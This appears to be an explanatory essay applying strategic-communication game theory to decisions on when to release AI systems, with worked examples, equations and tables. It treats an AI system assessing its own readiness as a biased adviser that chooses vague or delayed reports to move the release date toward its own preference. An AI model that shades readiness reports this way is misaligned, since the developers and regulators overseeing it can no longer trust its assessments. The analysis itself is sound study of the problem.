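# Deciding when to deploy AI systems from their own readiness assessments

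## The release decision and what a single assessment can reveal

AI developers often have a working capability well before they release it. The choice of release date depends heavily on a *readiness assessment*, a report from whoever knows the system best on whether to release it now or later. The assessor usually has its own view of the date and usually cannot prove everything it reports. Economists have studied this kind of advice since the early 1980s under the name of strategic communication, mostly with firms and expert consultants in mind.

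Suppose a company has trained a model that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to break into them. If the company releases the model too early, the safeguards will let some misuse through, and nobody can undo the break-ins that follow. If the company waits too long, existing flaws go unrepaired and a less careful rival may release a similar model first. The chief executive picks the release date, but the testing team knows how well the safeguards hold and how long the repairs will take, and she sees only what the team chooses to write down.

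The *principal* is whoever makes the decision, and the *adviser* is the better informed party. Here the chief executive is the principal and the testing team is the adviser, but the same roles occur at other levels. If a regulator has to approve the release, the regulator is the principal and the whole company is the adviser, since it holds the test results. If a developer asks an AI system whether it, or a successor it helped to build, is fit for release, the system is the adviser. Saying that an AI system "prefers" a date need only mean that it picks the reports that bring release closer to that date.

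Principals and advisers disagree about timing for ordinary reasons. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) gives the examples of a product manager who favours an early launch because he wants to build an empire, and a plant manager who favours a late shutdown because he would have to relocate. Similarly, a safety team may favour a late release if it will be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a quick launch. A developer short of revenue may want to release earlier than its regulator would like. A difference in impatience is enough to cause the problem, since Grenadier and colleagues get the same results when the two sides agree about costs but discount the future at different rates.

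The *right date* is the date the principal would choose if she knew everything the adviser knows. An adviser who prefers an earlier date has an *early bias*, and one who prefers a later date has a *late bias*. Bias is measured against the principal's own aims, so the word implies no criticism. If executives give too little weight to harm that falls on outsiders, a safety team with perfectly balanced judgement has a late bias relative to them. Grenadier and colleagues highlight this case and find that when a top manager leans early and an adviser does not, the timing can be unbiased even though the manager keeps formal authority, but only with repeated communication. Every figure below for the principal's loss is likewise measured against her own aims, which the public may not share.

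### Waiting as an option

Deciding when to release an AI system is a *stopping problem*. At each moment the principal either releases the system, which is irreversible, or waits and can choose again later. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Because waiting keeps the choice open, it has value beyond the repairs it allows. Economists call this extra value the option value of waiting.

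The general model in Grenadier and colleagues puts a size on it. Release at time $t$ pays the principal $\theta X(t) - I$. Here $X(t)$ is the state of the market, which both sides can see and which moves partly at random; $I$ is the one-off cost of going ahead; and $\theta$ is the quality of the project, which only the adviser knows. A principal who knew $\theta$ would not release as soon as the value $\theta X(t)$ covered the cost. She would hold on until

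$$\theta X(t) = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\, I,$$

where $\beta$ is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on the drift and volatility of $X$. In one of the paper's illustrations the discount rate is 15%, the drift 5% and the volatility 20%. Those values make $\beta$ about 2.1, so the principal should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost. If she went ahead at break-even she would give up the chance to see whether conditions got worse.

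Waiting also has a downside, which the discount rate reflects. Grenadier and colleagues suggest reading their 15% rate as 5% interest plus a 10% rate at which the opportunity disappears. For an AI developer, the opportunity would most obviously disappear if a competitor released first.

### The running example

The question of what an adviser can reveal does not need random markets. Grenadier and colleagues drop them in an appendix and keep a much simpler case, which goes like this:

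- The right date, $\theta$, lies somewhere between 1 and 2 years from now, and every date in that range is equally likely.
- The adviser knows $\theta$ from the start. The principal knows only the range.
- If release happens at date $t$, the principal loses $(t-\theta)^2$, the squared distance from the right date.
- The adviser's ideal date is $\theta + d$ if it has a late bias and $\theta - d$ if it has an early bias, and it loses the squared distance from that ideal. The bias size $d$ is 1/8 of a year, about six and a half weeks.
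- Both sides know the size and direction of the bias.

Without advice, the principal does best to release at 1.5, the middle of the range. Her expected loss is then the variance of a uniform draw from an interval of length one, which is 1/12, or about 0.0833 squared years. The square root of this is about 0.29 years, so she typically misses the right date by about 15 weeks.

Squared loss penalizes a release three months early as much as one three months late. For a dangerous capability this is surely wrong, and a principal who feared early release more would wait beyond 1.5 if she had to guess. An asymmetric loss would change the numbers below but not the pattern behind them, which requires only that each side's payoff falls smoothly on both sides of a single best date, and that a later right date makes both sides want a later release.

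### Why an exact date is not credible

Suppose the adviser speaks once, today, and the principal then fixes the date. Suppose also that the message is *cheap talk*, which means that nobody can verify it and sending it does not itself affect either side's payoff. In Sobel's (2007) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, those payoffs depend only on the true state and the action.

The principal has no power of *commitment*, meaning that she cannot bind herself in advance to a rule that she would later gain by breaking. After hearing the adviser's message, she does whatever looks best to her at that point. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, that meets two conditions. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the principal's beliefs after each message match how the adviser actually sends messages.

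An adviser with a bias can't be relied on to name the right date. Suppose the right date is 1.4 and the adviser prefers a date an eighth later. If the principal takes its recommendation at face value, the adviser does better to name 1.525, and gets exactly the date it wants. She knows about the bias, so she subtracts an eighth. Now the adviser does better to name 1.65, and she does better to subtract a quarter. Whatever she subtracts, the adviser gains by adding another eighth, so the two never settle. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) gives the general argument that if the recommendation revealed everything, the principal would always take her own favourite action, and an adviser with a different favourite would then want to misreport.

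The argument depends on the adviser being able to misstate the truth by a small amount. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, considers a state that can take only four values, spaced a quarter apart. With a bias of 3/16, full honesty is still not an equilibrium, because claiming the next value up puts the outcome 1/16 from the adviser's ideal, while telling the truth leaves it 3/16 away. With a bias of 1/8 or less, claiming the next value up overshoots the ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short of it, so the adviser gains nothing by lying and full honesty is an equilibrium. So if the right release date could fall only on one of a few well-separated days, a modest bias would do no damage. But readiness usually changes more gradually, and Wolitzky points out that full honesty is no longer an equilibrium when the possible states are close enough together.

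### Where the line has to fall

Since asking for an exact date doesn't work, the principal might ask only whether the right date falls in the first or second half of the range. If she believes the answer, she releases at the middle of the reported half, either 1.25 or 1.75.

An adviser with a late bias compares those two release dates with its own ideal, $\theta + 1/8$, and picks the nearer. The midpoint of the two release dates is 1.5, so the adviser will answer "second half" for every right date above 1.375. That answer is false for right dates between 1.375 and 1.5. The principal can work this out, so she reads "first half" as 1 to 1.375 and "second half" as 1.375 to 2, and moves her release dates to 1.1875 and 1.6875. But this moves the midpoint, and the adviser now switches at 1.3125. The next round puts the switch at about 1.281. Every round halves the remaining distance to 1.25, where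 neither side has a reason to change.

An equation finds the same line directly. Let $x$ be the boundary between an earlier and a later report. The principal releases at the middle of the interval she hears, so at $(1+x)/2$ or at $(x+2)/2$. An adviser whose right date is exactly $x$ must be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise advisers just to one side of the line would cross it. With squared losses, indifference means that its ideal date lies halfway between the two release dates:

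$$x + d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{x+2}{2}\right) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{3}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 1.5 - 2d.$$

At $d = 1/8$ this gives 1.25. For an early bias, the adviser's ideal is $x - d$, so the boundary becomes $1.5 + 2d$, which is 1.75 at the same $d$.

| | Late bias | Early bias |
|---|---|---|
| Right dates behind the earlier report | 1 to 1.25 | 1 to 1.75 |
| Release after the earlier report | 1.125 | 1.375 |
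| Right dates behind the later report | 1.25 to 2 | 1.75 to 2 |
| Release after the later report | 1.625 | 1.875 |
| Principal's expected loss | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |

The appendix of Grenadier and colleagues swaps these two partitions, putting the break for a late bias at 1.75. This must be a slip, because some advisers would then misreport. With the break at 1.75, the principal would release at 1.375 after the earlier report and at 1.875 after the later one. A late-leaning adviser with a right date of 1.6 wants release at 1.725, which is closer to 1.875, so it would send the later report even though 1.6 falls before the break.

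The loss in the last row is a weighted average over the two intervals. With a late bias, the right date falls in the short interval a quarter of the time, and the principal's expected loss there is $(1/4)^2/12$, or 0.0052. In the other three quarters of cases it is $(3/4)^2/12$, or 0.0469. The weighted average is 0.0365, less than half of her loss without advice, and her typical miss falls from fifteen weeks to about ten. An early bias reverses the order of the intervals, so the average is the same. When the adviser speaks only once, the size of the bias therefore determines how much the principal learns, and its direction affects only which end of the range she learns less about.

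Economists say that different states of readiness *pool* when they lead to the same report and the same release date. In this example, when a safety team with a late bias says "soon", the right date falls within a known quarter of a year, and the principal typically misses it by under four weeks. "Not yet" covers three quarters of a year, and she typically misses by about eleven weeks. "Not yet" is less precise because the team is tempted to say it even when the truth is "fairly soon", whereas it has no wish to say "soon" when the truth is "much later". Advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning is therefore more precise, but it comes only one time in four here.

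### How many reports a bias allows

If two reports are better than none, three ought to be better still. At $d = 1/8$ three are impossible.

If a boundary $x$ has an interval of length $\ell$ before it and one of length $\ell'$ after it, the principal releases at $x - \ell/2$ or $x + \ell'/2$. The midpoint of these two dates is $x + (\ell' - \ell)/4$. For a late bias this must equal $x + d$, so $\ell' = \ell + 4d$, and each interval is longer than the one before it by four times the bias. For an early bias, each is shorter by the same amount. At $d = 1/8$ the step is half a year, so three intervals would have lengths $\ell$, $\ell + 0.5$ and $\ell + 1$. Even with $\ell = 0$ these add up to 1.5 years, more than the one year available.

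Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the general rule for an interval of length one. For $N$ reports the shortest interval has length $(1 - 2dN(N-1))/N$, and an equilibrium with $N$ reports exists only if that is positive. So two reports need a bias below 1/4, three need a bias below 1/12 and four a bias below 1/24. The largest possible number is

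$$N = \left\lceil -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + 2/d}\, \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Applied to the running example, with the expected loss worked out from the interval lengths, the rule gives the following.

| Bias size $d$ | Most reports possible | Expected loss | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | 0.0063 | 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 0.0126 | 6 weeks |
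| 1 month (1/12) | 2 | 0.0278 | 9 weeks |
| 6.5 weeks (1/8) | 2 | 0.0365 | 10 weeks |
| 10.4 weeks (1/5) | 2 | 0.0608 | 13 weeks |
| 3 months (1/4) | 1 | 0.0833 | 15 weeks |

The top row is perhaps the most surprising. The two sides disagree by a single week and the adviser knows the right date exactly, yet the principal still misses it by about four weeks because the disagreement impairs communication. In the bottom row, communication has failed completely. At $d = 1/4$ the boundary $1.5 - 2d$ has reached 1, so the earlier report covers nothing, and the principal is back to guessing 1.5.

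These are instances of a theorem from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which founded this line of work. Under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium of such a game, the informed side divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state. The paper also shows that, under further assumptions, the decision maker's expected payoff rises as the two sides' preferences move closer together, provided that they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to the faulty step and corrected the proof, so the theorem still holds.

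The number of reports must be finite whether or not losses are squared. For any two release dates that the adviser can bring about through its report, there is some right date $x$ at which it is indifferent between them, and its ideal date at $x$ must lie between the two. The adviser never brings about the later release when the right date is before $x$, or the earlier release when the right date is after $x$, so the principal's ideal date at $x$ must also lie between them. The two release dates are therefore at least as far apart as the adviser's and principal's ideal dates at $x$, and only finitely many release dates with that spacing fit into a year.

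All of this assumes that the adviser's ideal date depends on the truth. An adviser that wants release tomorrow whatever the tests show cannot reveal anything through cheap talk, because it would always send whichever message brings the earliest release. According to Sobel, talk can be informative only if the adviser's preferences over the principal's actions differ from one state to another. Checking this first may well be more useful to a principal than trying to estimate $d$. A developer that would choose a later date if it knew of a serious flaw can still inform its regulator, even if its preferred date is always a bit too early.

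### Assessments that nobody uses

A small bias makes informative talk possible but does not guarantee it. There is always also what economists call a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the assessment carries no information. If the principal ignores what the adviser writes, the adviser has no reason to make its words depend on the truth, and if the words do not depend on the truth, the principal is right to ignore them. In the running example, she releases at 1.5 whatever the document contains. A sign-off that everyone treats as a formality is much like this, and neither side can fix it alone.

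The adviser loses from this too. Because the principal always releases at the average right date given the report, her errors average to zero, and the adviser's expected loss equals the principal's plus $d^2$, as Wolitzky shows for squared losses in general. At $d = 1/8$, the adviser expects to lose 0.0521 with two reports and 0.0990 with babbling. So before the adviser learns the right date, both sides prefer the equilibrium with more reports. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that this equilibrium is the natural one to expect.

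Wolitzky describes a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives this some formal support. Suppose a late-leaning adviser knows that the right date is 1, the earliest possible. Under babbling, the principal releases at 1.5, but the adviser wants release at 1.125. If it could convince her that the right date is 1, she would release at 1, which is 0.125 from the adviser's ideal instead of 0.375. The adviser would therefore like to reveal the right date, and its claim would be easy to believe because it goes against its known leaning. An equilibrium in which the adviser still has this incentive looks unstable. The two-report equilibrium removes the incentive, since an adviser with a right date of 1 already gets release at 1.125. Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed ruling out equilibria in which the incentive remains, and in the uniform case with squared losses this leaves only the equilibrium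 with the most reports. Sobel adds that the same equilibrium is selected if lying slightly lowers the adviser's payoff, or if there is a tiny chance that the adviser simply tells the truth and the principal simply believes what she is told, as long as later right dates never lead to earlier-sounding messages.

This gives some reason for optimism about assessments among people who understand one another's incentives. It predicts less reliably what will happen in any particular organisation, where people may have got into the habit of not listening.

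### Vague and true

The model suggests that a vague readiness assessment need not be evasive, though people tend to hear it that way. When the late-leaning adviser's right date is 1.6, its equilibrium report amounts to "not before 1.25", which is true and which the principal believes. If it added "to be exact, 1.6", that would also be true, but an adviser with a right date of 1.475 would gladly say the same thing, because 1.6 is the release date it wants. The principal cannot tell the two apart, so she cannot act on the extra precision. "Not before 1.25" is therefore the most informative thing this adviser can say that is both true and credible.

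Pressing a biased adviser for a firm date may therefore gain the principal nothing. She will get a date, but once she corrects for the adviser's bias, she will know only the interval she could have had anyway. If she forgets to correct for it, she ends up with the adviser's preferred date.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues review the laboratory literature and report that human subjects pass on less information as preferences diverge, as the theory predicts, but often tell more of the truth than even the most informative equilibrium allows. In the same paper's own experiments, language models in the adviser's role exceeded that equilibrium by a wide margin. The partition result is therefore better read as what a principal can count on from an adviser that competently pursues its own preferred date. An adviser that has scruples, or has not thought the game through, may tell her more.

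The result also depends on restrictions that a principal can sometimes lift. Wolitzky compares cheap talk with two related cases. If the decision maker can bind herself in advance, for instance by letting the adviser choose the date within limits (*delegation*), she can achieve more outcomes, because she no longer has to do what looks best to her after every message. If the available messages depend on the truth, as with test results that the adviser can withhold but not fake (*hard evidence*), the adviser can no longer make some false claims. A further restriction is specific to timing. The adviser in this example spoke only once, a full year before the earliest possible right date, but a real principal can ask again next month, when she can no longer choose the release dates that have passed.

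## Repeated assessments from an adviser who wants to wait

A principal who can keep asking gains a great deal if her adviser has a late bias. Consider the adviser in the running example who wants release an eighth of a year after the right date. Suppose it says either "wait" or "release" at every moment until release, instead of writing one report today. Grenadier and colleagues show that there is then an equilibrium in which the adviser says "wait" until its own preferred date and "release" from then on, and the principal follows this advice up to a cutoff near the end of the range.

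If the right date is 1.4, for instance, the adviser says "wait" until 1.525 and then switches to "release". The principal can then work out that the right date was 1.4, about six and a half weeks earlier. She would rather have released then, but any further delay would take her further from that date, so she releases at once. This is the date the adviser wanted, so it has no reason to switch earlier or later.

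The same adviser could not have told her "1.4" a year in advance, because she would have released at 1.4. It can reveal the truth at 1.525 because she can no longer use it to release earlier than the adviser wants. A binding promise to follow the adviser would have had the same effect, but she would break an ordinary promise as soon as she learned the right date. Here she learns the date too late to gain from breaking a promise, so the delay can replace a binding one. Delay cannot do this when the adviser is biased toward releasing early, because that adviser speaks before the right date and the principal can use what she learns to wait longer.

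The adviser needs only two possible answers, "release" and "wait". Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, in *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations*, prove that a richer set of messages would not improve the timing, because the principal can only release or wait. The adviser conveys all its information by when it changes its answer. The adviser and principal needn't talk continuously either. If they met once a month, the adviser would say "release" at the meeting nearest to its preferred date, and this would add only about 0.0006 to the principal's expected loss.

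### When the principal stops waiting

Every "wait" tells the principal something. If the adviser is still saying it at time $t$, its preferred date is later than $t$, so the right date is later than $t - d$. The remaining right dates run from $t-d$ to 2, all equally likely, and their average is

$$m(t) = \frac{(t - d) + 2}{2}.$$

At $t = 1.5$, the remaining right dates run from 1.375 to 2 and average 1.6875. That average is still later than the current time, so releasing now would be too early even if the principal expected to hear nothing more. But the average rises only half as fast as $t$, and they are equal, $t = m(t)$, when $t = 2 - d = 1.875$. By then only right dates between 1.75 and 2 remain, with an average of 1.875, and the principal releases without the adviser's go-ahead.

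It might seem that she should hold out longer, since the adviser would go on revealing right dates after 1.875. To check this, suppose that she plans to follow the adviser until some date $\tau$ and then release regardless. Her expected loss is

$$\int_1^{\tau - d} d^2\, d\theta + \int_{\tau - d}^{2} (\tau - \theta)^2\, d\theta,$$

and its derivative with respect to $\tau$ is $d^2 - (2-\tau)^2$. This is negative until $\tau = 2 - d$ and positive for a while afterwards, so 1.875 is the best cutoff. The adviser whose word she would gain by waiting slightly past $\tau$ wants release at about $\tau$ anyway, so hearing from it is worth almost nothing. The only real effect of a later cutoff is to delay release for all the right dates that remain, which helps only while their average is ahead of the clock.

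The adviser can't gain by lying near the cutoff. If its right release date is later than 1.75, it would prefer release after 1.875, but the principal won't wait that long, and speaking sooner would leave the adviser worse off.

The principal's expected loss now has two parts. With probability $1 - 2d$ she follows the adviser and loses $d^2$. With probability $2d$ she releases in the middle of an interval of length $2d$, where her expected loss is $(2d)^2/12$. Together these give

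$$(1-2d)\,d^2 + 2d \cdot \frac{(2d)^2}{12} = d^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}d^3.$$

At $d = 1/8$ this is 0.0130, compared with 0.0365 with a single report and 0.0833 without advice. The adviser's own expected loss falls proportionally more, from 0.0521 with a single report to 0.0052.

| Bias size $d$ | Principal stops waiting at | Expected loss | Typical miss | Typical miss with one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
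| 1 week | 1.98 | 0.0004 | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| 1 month (1/12) | 1.92 | 0.0062 | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 6.5 weeks (1/8) | 1.875 | 0.0130 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 3 months (1/4) | 1.75 | 0.0417 | 11 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 6 months (1/2) | 1.50 | 0.0833 | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |

When the principal and the adviser disagree by one week, repeated assessments reduce her typical miss to about one week, from about four with a single report. At a bias of three months, where a single report was useless, repeated assessments still halve her loss. At six months they no longer help, because the earliest such an adviser would say "release" is 1.5, and by then the principal is ready to release anyway.

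### Accurate information that arrives late

At $d = 1/8$, the principal learns the right date exactly in three cases out of four, but only after it has passed, which is too late to release on time. For right dates between 1 and 1.25, she would do better with the single report, which is vague but comes early enough for her to release at 1.125, with an expected loss of 0.0052. When she follows the adviser over time, her loss on the same right dates is 0.0156, three times as much. She still does better overall by following the adviser, because of the later right dates, which a single "not yet" narrowed only to a range of nine months.

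A safety team that behaves like this adviser will spend the last six and a half weeks recommending a delay that it knows the chief executive would not want. She understands this, so the advice doesn't deceive her, but she is still worse off.

For a dangerous capability, though, releasing too late may be much less harmful than releasing too early. With no advice, or with a single report, the principal releases too early half the time. With repeated assessments, she does so only if the right date falls after 1.875, which happens one time in eight, and then by at most six and a half weeks. Squared loss doesn't capture this advantage because it treats early and late errors of the same size alike. If each premature release hurt her $k$ times as much as an equally late one, the same calculation would put the cutoff at $2 - d/\sqrt{k}$. With $k = 4$, she would follow the adviser until about 1.94.

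### The option model

The running example treats the right date as a fixed point on the calendar. In the full model of Grenadier and colleagues, the right moment also depends on the state of the market, and $\theta$ is the quality of the project instead of a date, so a high $\theta$ calls for an *early* release. The principal knows only that $\theta$ lies between a lowest value $\underline\theta$ and 1, with every value equally likely. The public state $X(t)$ follows a geometric Brownian motion,

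$$dX = \alpha X\,dt + \sigma X\,dW,$$

which means that it grows at an average rate $\alpha$ and that random shocks, proportional to its current size, push it up or down. The volatility $\sigma$ measures how large those shocks are. Both sides discount the future at a rate $r$ greater than $\alpha$.

Release pays the principal $\theta X - I$, as before, and the adviser $\theta X - I + b$. A late bias means that $b$ is negative, so the adviser behaves as if release cost $I - b$, which is more than the true cost $I$. The principal's ideal threshold is the one given earlier, now written in terms of $X$, and the adviser's has the same form:

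$$X_P^*(\theta) = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\cdot\frac{I}{\theta}, \qquad X_A^*(\theta) = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\cdot\frac{I-b}{\theta},$$

where $\beta$ is the positive root of $\tfrac12\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + \alpha\beta - r = 0$. The adviser's threshold is higher than the principal's by the same proportion at every quality.

The first part of the paper's Proposition 1 covers late bias. As long as $b$ is greater than $-\frac{1-\underline\theta}{1+\underline\theta}I$, there is an equilibrium with a cutoff threshold $X^*$ and a matching cutoff quality $\hat\theta^*$:

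$$X^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\cdot\frac{I+b}{\underline\theta}, \qquad \hat\theta^* = \frac{I-b}{I+b}\,\underline\theta.$$

The adviser says "release" when $X$ first reaches the adviser's own threshold or $X^*$, whichever is lower. The principal releases when she hears this, and she releases at $X^*$ whatever she hears. She learns something from "wait" only when $X$ reaches a new high. If the market then slumps, hearing "wait" again adds nothing to what she inferred at the peak. She does as well in this equilibrium as under the best rule she could have committed to in advance, even though she makes no commitment.

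Her behaviour has to satisfy two incentive conditions. The first, called the ex post condition, is that she wants to release as soon as the adviser says so. If she hears "release" below $X^*$, she learns the quality $\theta$ and sees that $X$ has already passed her own threshold, so more delay would only hurt. If she hears it at $X^*$, she knows only that the quality lies between $\underline\theta$ and $\hat\theta^*$, and she will learn nothing more. The best threshold for a project of average quality in that range is exactly $X^*$, so she releases then.

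The second, or ex ante, condition is that she doesn't want to release before the adviser recommends it. Grenadier and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If she preferred to release immediately at some point before $X^*$, a rule with its cutoff at that point would serve her better than the rule with its cutoff at $X^*$. But they have already shown that the $X^*$ rule is the best available even with commitment, so there can be no such point.

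The paper's illustration sets $r = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\sigma = 0.2$, $\underline\theta = 0.15$, $I = 1$ and $b = -0.25$. The first three values give $\beta \approx 2.09$ and $\beta/(\beta - 1) \approx 1.92$. The cutoff quality is $(1.25/0.75)\times 0.15 = 0.25$, and the cutoff threshold is $1.92 \times 0.75/0.15$, or about 9.6.

| Quality $\theta$ | Principal's ideal threshold | Adviser's ideal threshold | Threshold in equilibrium |
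|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.15 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 9.6 |

For every quality above 0.25, the principal waits until $X$ is 25% higher than she would like. By the formulas, she loses only about 4.5% of what the project would be worth to her with perfect timing, because the project is also worth more by the time she releases. Averaged over all qualities, she gets about 96% of the value she would have if she knew $\theta$ from the start. Without advice, she would release at a threshold of about 3.3 and get 83%. So the adviser's truthful but late advice is worth having here, even though the adviser's bias is a quarter of the project's cost.

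### Very large biases

If the adviser's bias is too large, the principal should ignore the adviser. In the illustration, the limit is a $b$ of about $-0.74$, close to three quarters of the cost of release. Beyond that limit, the loss from waiting for the adviser's word exceeds the value of the information, so the principal releases at 3.3 whatever the adviser says. The same thing happened in the running example at a bias of six months.

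When $\underline\theta = 0$, so that the project may be almost worthless, there is no cutoff, and the principal follows the adviser however long it takes. Once she has ruled out every quality above some $\hat\theta$, the remaining problem is a scaled-down copy of the original, so if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it always will be. She therefore learns the exact quality of every project for any $b$ between $-I$ and 0. Yet as $b$ approaches $-I$, the adviser's threshold approaches twice her own, and her expected payoff falls to what she would get with no advice.

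*Persuading the Principal to Wait* finds a related limit for an adviser that controls tests instead of just talking. If the adviser wants to wait much longer than the principal does, it releases information gradually. The principal benefits from the information only when the adviser's bias toward waiting is small.

Even with a moderate bias, there are other equilibria besides the good one. In one, the principal ignores the adviser, and in others the adviser speaks only at widely spaced thresholds. For $\underline\theta = 0$, Grenadier and colleagues show that the good equilibrium gives the principal a higher expected payoff than any other, and that the adviser also does better in it at every quality. The two sides therefore still agree on the best equilibrium after the adviser learns the truth, whereas in the single-report game they agreed only beforehand. This makes it more plausible that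 they would settle on it.

Grenadier and colleagues find that when the late bias comes from the adviser's greater patience, the result for $\underline\theta = 0$ holds only if the gap in patience is not too wide. At the drift and volatility above, their condition implies that a principal who discounts at 15% a year can usefully follow an adviser who discounts at between about 7.7% and 15%. They get the same result for shutting down a project when the adviser wants to keep it going too long.

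### When some right dates are more likely than others

So far every right date, or every quality, has been equally likely. Proposition 4 of Grenadier and colleagues extends the result to other distributions that meet two conditions. Write $\Phi$ for the distribution of quality and $\phi$ for its density. First, $\Phi(\theta) + \frac{b}{I}\theta\phi(\theta)$ must never fall as $\theta$ rises, which ensures that the best rule with commitment still has a single cutoff. Second, the equation

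$$E[\tilde\theta \mid \tilde\theta \le \theta] = \frac{I}{I-b}\,\theta$$

must have at most one solution. The left side is the average quality of the projects still possible once the principal has ruled out everything above $\theta$, and the solution is the quality at which she stops waiting. The bias must again not be too large.

A normal distribution truncated to a range of positive values meets both conditions. So does a power distribution, $\Phi(\theta) = \left(\frac{\theta - \underline\theta}{\bar\theta - \underline\theta}\right)^a$, where $\bar\theta$ is the highest quality, as long as $a$ is at most 1. When $a$ is above 1, which makes good projects more common than bad ones, the first condition fails. The theorem then no longer guarantees that communication will work, although it still might.

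The second condition is easier to understand in the running example. There the principal stopped when the time reached the average of the remaining right dates, which happens only once when the dates are equally likely. Suppose instead that the right date is almost certainly between 1 and 1.2, with a 1% chance that a deep flaw pushes it to 3. The average right date is then 1.119. The adviser, still with a bias of an eighth, never says "release" before 1.125, which is already past the average. Going by the average alone, the principal should release at 1.125 without waiting for the adviser to say so.

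That would be a mistake, because her expected loss would be about 0.039, nearly all of it from the 1% case, compared with at most 0.0156 if she follows the adviser. If the adviser still says "wait" after 1.325, she knows that the deep flaw is there, and the average rises to 3. So a small chance of a serious problem can justify waiting for an adviser who is biased toward delay, even well past the point where the release looks due on average.

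### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Grenadier and colleagues assume that both the principal and the adviser know the adviser's bias. But when the adviser recommends release, the principal only needs to know that it is biased toward waiting. An adviser with that bias recommends release after the right date has passed, so she should release at once, however large the bias is. She needs to know its size only to choose her cutoff.

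The direction of the bias matters more. Suppose she thinks that the adviser has a late bias of an eighth with probability $q$, and otherwise an early bias of the same size. If she hears "release" at 1.5, the right date is either 1.375 or 1.625. When $q$ is at least one half, the average of these dates, weighted by their probabilities, is no later than 1.5, so she releases immediately. An early-leaning adviser can therefore pass for a late-leaning one and get the date it wants too, unless that date is before 1.125. A late-leaning adviser never says "release" that early, so doing so would reveal an early bias. An early-leaning adviser that wants release before 1.125 does best to wait until then.

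With these strategies the principal's cutoff is still 1.875, and her expected loss is 0.0130 whichever way the adviser leans. If she learned that the adviser had an early bias, the arrangement would fail, because she would respond to each "release" by waiting another eighth of a year. In this example she is better off not knowing the adviser's bias. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, a study of cheap talk with uncertain biases, similarly finds that disclosing the expert's bias never benefits either the expert or the decision maker.

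Relying on this would be rash for a dangerous system. If $q$ is below one half, the principal delays after hearing "release", so an early-leaning adviser can no longer get its preferred date by recommending release on that date. The required probability also rises with the harm from early release. If releasing too early is four times as bad as releasing too late, she should release immediately on the adviser's recommendation only if she is at least 80% sure that it leans late.

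## Repeated assessments from an adviser who wants to release early

Suppose the adviser in the running example instead prefers to release an eighth of a year before the right date, and again says either "wait" or "release" at every moment. If it followed the late-leaning adviser's strategy, it would say "wait" until its own preferred date and "release" from then on. If the right date were 1.4, it would first say "release" at 1.275. The principal could then work out the right date and, since it would still be six and a half weeks away, she would wait and release at 1.4.

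This would be perfect for her, but the adviser can do better. If it says "release" at 1.15 instead, she takes the right date to be 1.275 and releases then, which is when the adviser wanted. The adviser gains in the same way for other right dates, so "release" now comes a quarter of a year before the right date. Once she realizes this, she waits a quarter of a year after hearing it, and the adviser moves its recommendation forward again, to 1.025. Each time she corrects for the shift, the adviser says "release" another eighth of a year earlier. Eventually it says "release" from the outset whatever the right date is, and she learns nothing from it.

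This never starts with an adviser who prefers a late release, because the decision-maker learns the right date too late to correct for the bias. Grenadier and colleagues prove that when the adviser prefers an early release, no equilibrium matches the best rule the decision-maker could have committed to in advance, unless the bias is so large that the best rule ignores the adviser. They extend this result to other distributions of quality besides the uniform one.

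### Broad ranges of quality

The adviser can still communicate, but only in broad ranges. Grenadier and colleagues derive these ranges in the option model when the lowest possible quality is 0. The bias $b$ is now positive, so the adviser behaves as if release cost only $I - b$.

As with a late bias, ruling out the best projects leaves a scaled-down copy of the problem. The paper therefore looks for *stationary* equilibria, in which both sides treat the copy as they treated the original. If qualities between some fraction $\omega$ and 1 share the first release threshold, qualities between $\omega^2$ and $\omega$ must share the next one, and so on without end. The thresholds are $\bar X$, $\bar X/\omega$, $\bar X/\omega^2, \dots$

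An adviser whose quality is exactly $\omega$ has to be indifferent between the first two thresholds. At the first, its project is worth $\omega \bar X$. At the second, it is worth $\omega \cdot \bar X/\omega = \bar X$, but the adviser has to wait for this, and a payoff that arrives only when $X$ has grown by a factor of $1/\omega$ is worth $\omega^\beta$ times as much today. Indifference therefore requires

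$$\omega \bar X - (I - b) = \omega^\beta\left[\bar X - (I-b)\right],$$

and solving for $\bar X$ gives the first threshold as a function of $\omega$:

$$\bar X = Y(\omega) = \frac{(1-\omega^\beta)(I-b)}{\omega\,(1-\omega^{\beta-1})}.$$

The principal also has to be willing to release when the adviser says so. At the first threshold she learns only that the quality lies between $\omega$ and 1, so she treats the project as one of average quality, $(1+\omega)/2$. If the best threshold for such a project is still ahead, she will wait for it. She releases at once only if

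$$Y(\omega) \ge \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\cdot\frac{2I}{1+\omega}.$$

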